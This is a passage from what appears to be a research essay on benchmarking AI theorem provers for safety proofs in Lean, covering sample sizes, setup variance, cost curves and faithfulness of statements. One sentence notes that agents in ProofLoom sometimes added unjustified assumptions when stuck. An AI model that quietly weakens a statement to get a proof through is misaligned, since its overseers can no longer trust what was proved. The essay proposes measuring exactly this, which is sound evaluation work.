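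To separate the difficulty of the subject from the lack of supporting theory, each obligation whose theory is in the library needs a partner whose theory is missing. The noisy vehicle has a natural partner. Suppose that the disturbance acts continuously, so that the deviation follows

dx = −0.1x dt + 0.1 dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. The old certificate x² + 0.01(100 − t) still works. On average, x² changes at the rate −0.2x² + 0.01, and the allowance falls at the rate 0.01, so their sum never rises on average. The probability that the deviation reaches 5 within 100 time units is again at most 4%.

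The two proofs are about equally long on paper, but in Lean the continuous version needs the separate project on stochastic integrals. A prover that handles the other version but fails on the continuous one probably lacks the theory in that project, rather than skill with random systems. One can check this by rerunning the continuous version with the project's files in the prover's folder.

The builders should match the pairs by the length of a complete paper proof. Matching by the length of the Lean proof would obscure the effect of missing theory, because missing theory can make a Lean proof longer. A third group, made up of contest problems with paper proofs of similar length, would show how much the difference in subject affects performance when no theory is missing.

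Experts then have to audit every statement, using software to point to likely errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running automatic checkers first and a language model second. The checkers can flag subtraction of natural numbers, which could make the vehicle's noise allowance wrong. The language model is much less precise. On a set of problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. It was especially poor at detecting formal statements that misrepresent the original, so experts still have to check the statements it doesn't flag.

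Ammanamanchi and colleagues also suggest two precautions that take little effort. The first is to state unproved theorems with Lean's `proof_wanted` command, which prevents later proofs from using them as premises, as they could if the theorems were stated with `sorry`. The second is to turn off `autoImplicit`, which can make Lean treat a mistyped name as a new variable and accept the file.

### How many tasks and how many setups

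Suppose that an agent proves 90% of the obligations whose theory is in the library and 80% of those whose theory is missing. The number of tasks needed in each group to detect this, by the formula in Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions*, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the MRC CBU research unit in Cambridge, lists 201 per group. Smaller differences need far more tasks, such as about 680 per group to tell 90% from 85%.

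Comparing two provers takes fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to distinguish them, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out for video tests, so the number of tasks needed depends on how often the provers disagree. On AutoformBench, a stronger agent typically solved nearly everything that a weaker one did. If one prover solves 90% of tasks and another 80%, and they disagree on only 12%, then about 7.84 × 0.12 / 0.01 = 94 tasks are enough. The matched pairs would similarly reduce the number of tasks needed if the two members of a pair tend to be equally hard.

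Obligations from the same project resemble each other, which pushes the required sample size back up. With 20 obligations per project and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the sample has to be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, or about 570 per group. With five per project, the factor is 1.4, or about 275 obligations from 55 projects. Evaluations often ignore such problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

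Adding more tasks won't help much if the agent software is the main source of uncertainty. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would be the same under new test conditions. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its software, scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise those scores by less than 0.1.

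Some models work better with particular software. If the variance from this effect equals the variance from real differences between models, testing with one software setup limits reliability to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks there are. Four setups raise the limit to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. A team that has already chosen its software can ignore this, but a claim that one *model* is better at safety lemmas needs tests in several setups. Gemini 3 Flash got very different PutnamBench results in two simple loops, which is a warning against relying on one setup.

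### Success against budget

A single score also depends on when the test stops. Some of the best evidence for this comes from *Live Lean Triathlon*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues. Their benchmark has 110 theorems, from undergraduate to research level, and gives the prover either the formal statement alone, the statement with a list of intermediate lemmas in Lean, or the statement with a proof in ordinary language.

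Cao, Qiu and colleagues have tested agents on 20 of the theorems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved eight from the statement alone and 14 when also given either a written proof or Lean lemmas. It reached 14 much faster with the lemmas, because it had to translate the written proof into Lean. Without help it stopped improving early, and they think it stopped working on hard problems too soon. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was much slower, but it eventually solved more theorems without help than Claude did with the Lean lemmas. On bare statements, Claude would therefore rank first under a short time limit and DeepSeek under a long one.

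Claude's results seem to conflict with AutoformBench, where removing the textbook proof made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5. The sample of 20 is small, but persistence could explain much of the conflict, because the AutoformBench software told agents to continue when they gave up early. A written proof may mainly help an agent that would otherwise stop. In safety work, a new certificate often comes with a proof on paper, so testing without that proof could make an agent that gives up early look worse than it would be in practice.

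The results should be a curve for each prover, showing the share of obligations proved for $1, $10, $100 and so on, with and without the paper proof. The curves would also separate two effects of missing theory. If the curves for the matched groups reach the same height but one rises later, the missing theory makes proofs more expensive. If one levels off lower, the missing theory prevents the prover from finding some proofs at any budget tested.

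### Chains of obligations

A safety guarantee may depend on hundreds of proof obligations. If a prover has an independent 99% chance of proving each of 200 obligations, it proves all of them with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% each, the probability is about 82%.

By the formula above, measuring the difference between those two success rates takes over 1,000 tasks per group. Even solving all of 100 problems isn't enough, because a prover with a true success rate of 97% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time but complete a chain of 200 only 0.2% of the time.

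The calculation underestimates the chance of success for proofs, because Lean detects each failure and the prover can try again. With a second independent attempt at each obligation, the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the probability of completing all 200 rises to 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, and strong agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same theorems. Even so, with a 1% failure rate, about two of the 200 obligations would remain, and the engineers would know which ones. They could prove these themselves or change the design to avoid them.

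Lean accepts a valid proof even if the statement it proves has the wrong meaning, so retries don't help with this error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose formal version was weaker than he had intended. Nobody noticed until the AI prover Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof is therefore a useful warning, but a safety lemma that is too weak may still have a long proof.

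But not all 200 statements need this scrutiny. If Lean combines the obligations into one final theorem, a false intermediate lemma has no proof, and one that is too weak makes a later step fail. A misstated lemma that still supports the final theorem is harmless. People must still check the final theorem, the definitions it depends on, its assumptions, and anything that comes from outside Lean, such as a numerical check of the pendulum's condition. If there are 20 such items and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 82%, and more computing power for proofs won't raise it.

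The test should therefore score faithfulness separately. Its builders could plant errors in some definitions and assumptions, including errors that leave the theorem true but too weak, and count how many the agent reports before submitting a proof. They should also count how often an agent that writes its own definitions adds an unjustified assumption when it gets stuck, as ProofLoom's agents sometimes did without a Judge.

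### What existing benchmarks could supply

No existing benchmark has all of these features, but several have some of them:

| Benchmark | Useful feature | Main thing missing for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Live Lean Triathlon | Varies the help given and tracks success over time | Theorems about physical systems |
| AutoformBench | Expert-written statements that need new theory | Matched theorems whose theory exists |
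| RLMEval | The same theorems with and without technical lemmas | Results for frontier agents |
| SorryDB | Fresh gaps from working projects | An audit of the statements |
| CAM-Bench | Applied exercises with their context | Obligations from certificate projects |
| lean-eval | Deep theorems, some about motion | Equal budgets and a record of failures |

The Triathlon is the closest in design. Its developers restrict public release, plan to add 20 theorems every six months, and check each proof within a whole project. For the 20 theorems they tested, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate how much of the necessary material Mathlib contains, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they didn't match theorems for difficulty. Another model scored the theorems for mathematical depth, and the six with coverage below 0.3 averaged 0.55, while the two with coverage above 0.7 averaged 0.35. If agents did worse on the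 six low-coverage theorems, the reason could be missing theory or harder mathematics.

Cao, Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out mechanics and other applied physics because stating such theorems would require definitions from outside Mathlib. That was sensible for a general benchmark, but safety lemmas also need such definitions. The easiest way to build the new test may be to add certificate projects to the Triathlon's software.

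### Predictions to write down in advance

Whoever runs the test should publish the thresholds before seeing any results. Zhu did so and predicted that adjusting for release date would lower one figure by at least 15 percentage points. The figure fell by 14.9 points, and Zhu reported that the prediction had failed.

Tegmark and Omohundro's general skill, Yang and colleagues' narrow training and Arnal and colleagues' missing theory lead to different predictions. With a threshold of ten percentage points, which about 200 tasks per group can usually detect, the predictions could be these:

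| Measurement | General skill | Narrow training | Missing theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between contest and safety rankings, within each type of prover | Close | Weak among provers trained on contests | Close where the theory exists |
| Drop from contest problems to safety lemmas whose theory exists | Under 10 points | Over 10 points for provers trained on contests | Under 10 points |
| Further drop when the theory is missing | Under 10 points | No clear prediction | Over 10 points, recovered when the files are supplied |

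With 196 tasks per group and success rates near 90%, the margin of error for the drop is about six points. The observed drop would therefore have to be four points or less to show that the true drop is under ten points.

Incremental prediction tests whether a competition score helps predict success on safety lemmas once a good measure of general formal ability is included. If proving is one general skill, the score should add nothing, because both measure the same thing. If competition training is narrow, provers with higher competition scores should do no better on safety lemmas than others of equal general ability, and perhaps worse. A clearly positive result would fit neither view well. It would suggest that contests develop a particular skill that safety lemmas also need, most likely inventing expressions, such as the squares for Nesbitt's inequality or the vehicle's certificate.

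Small provers could also match the predictions for narrow training while frontier agents match those for missing theory. Rankings alone couldn't show that competition training caused the difference, because the models also differ in size. To find out, a developer would have to train two copies of one base model, one on contest problems and the other on the same number of applied lemmas, and give both the same test. The OptProver experiments came close, but they added applied material to a prover that had already been trained on olympiad problems.
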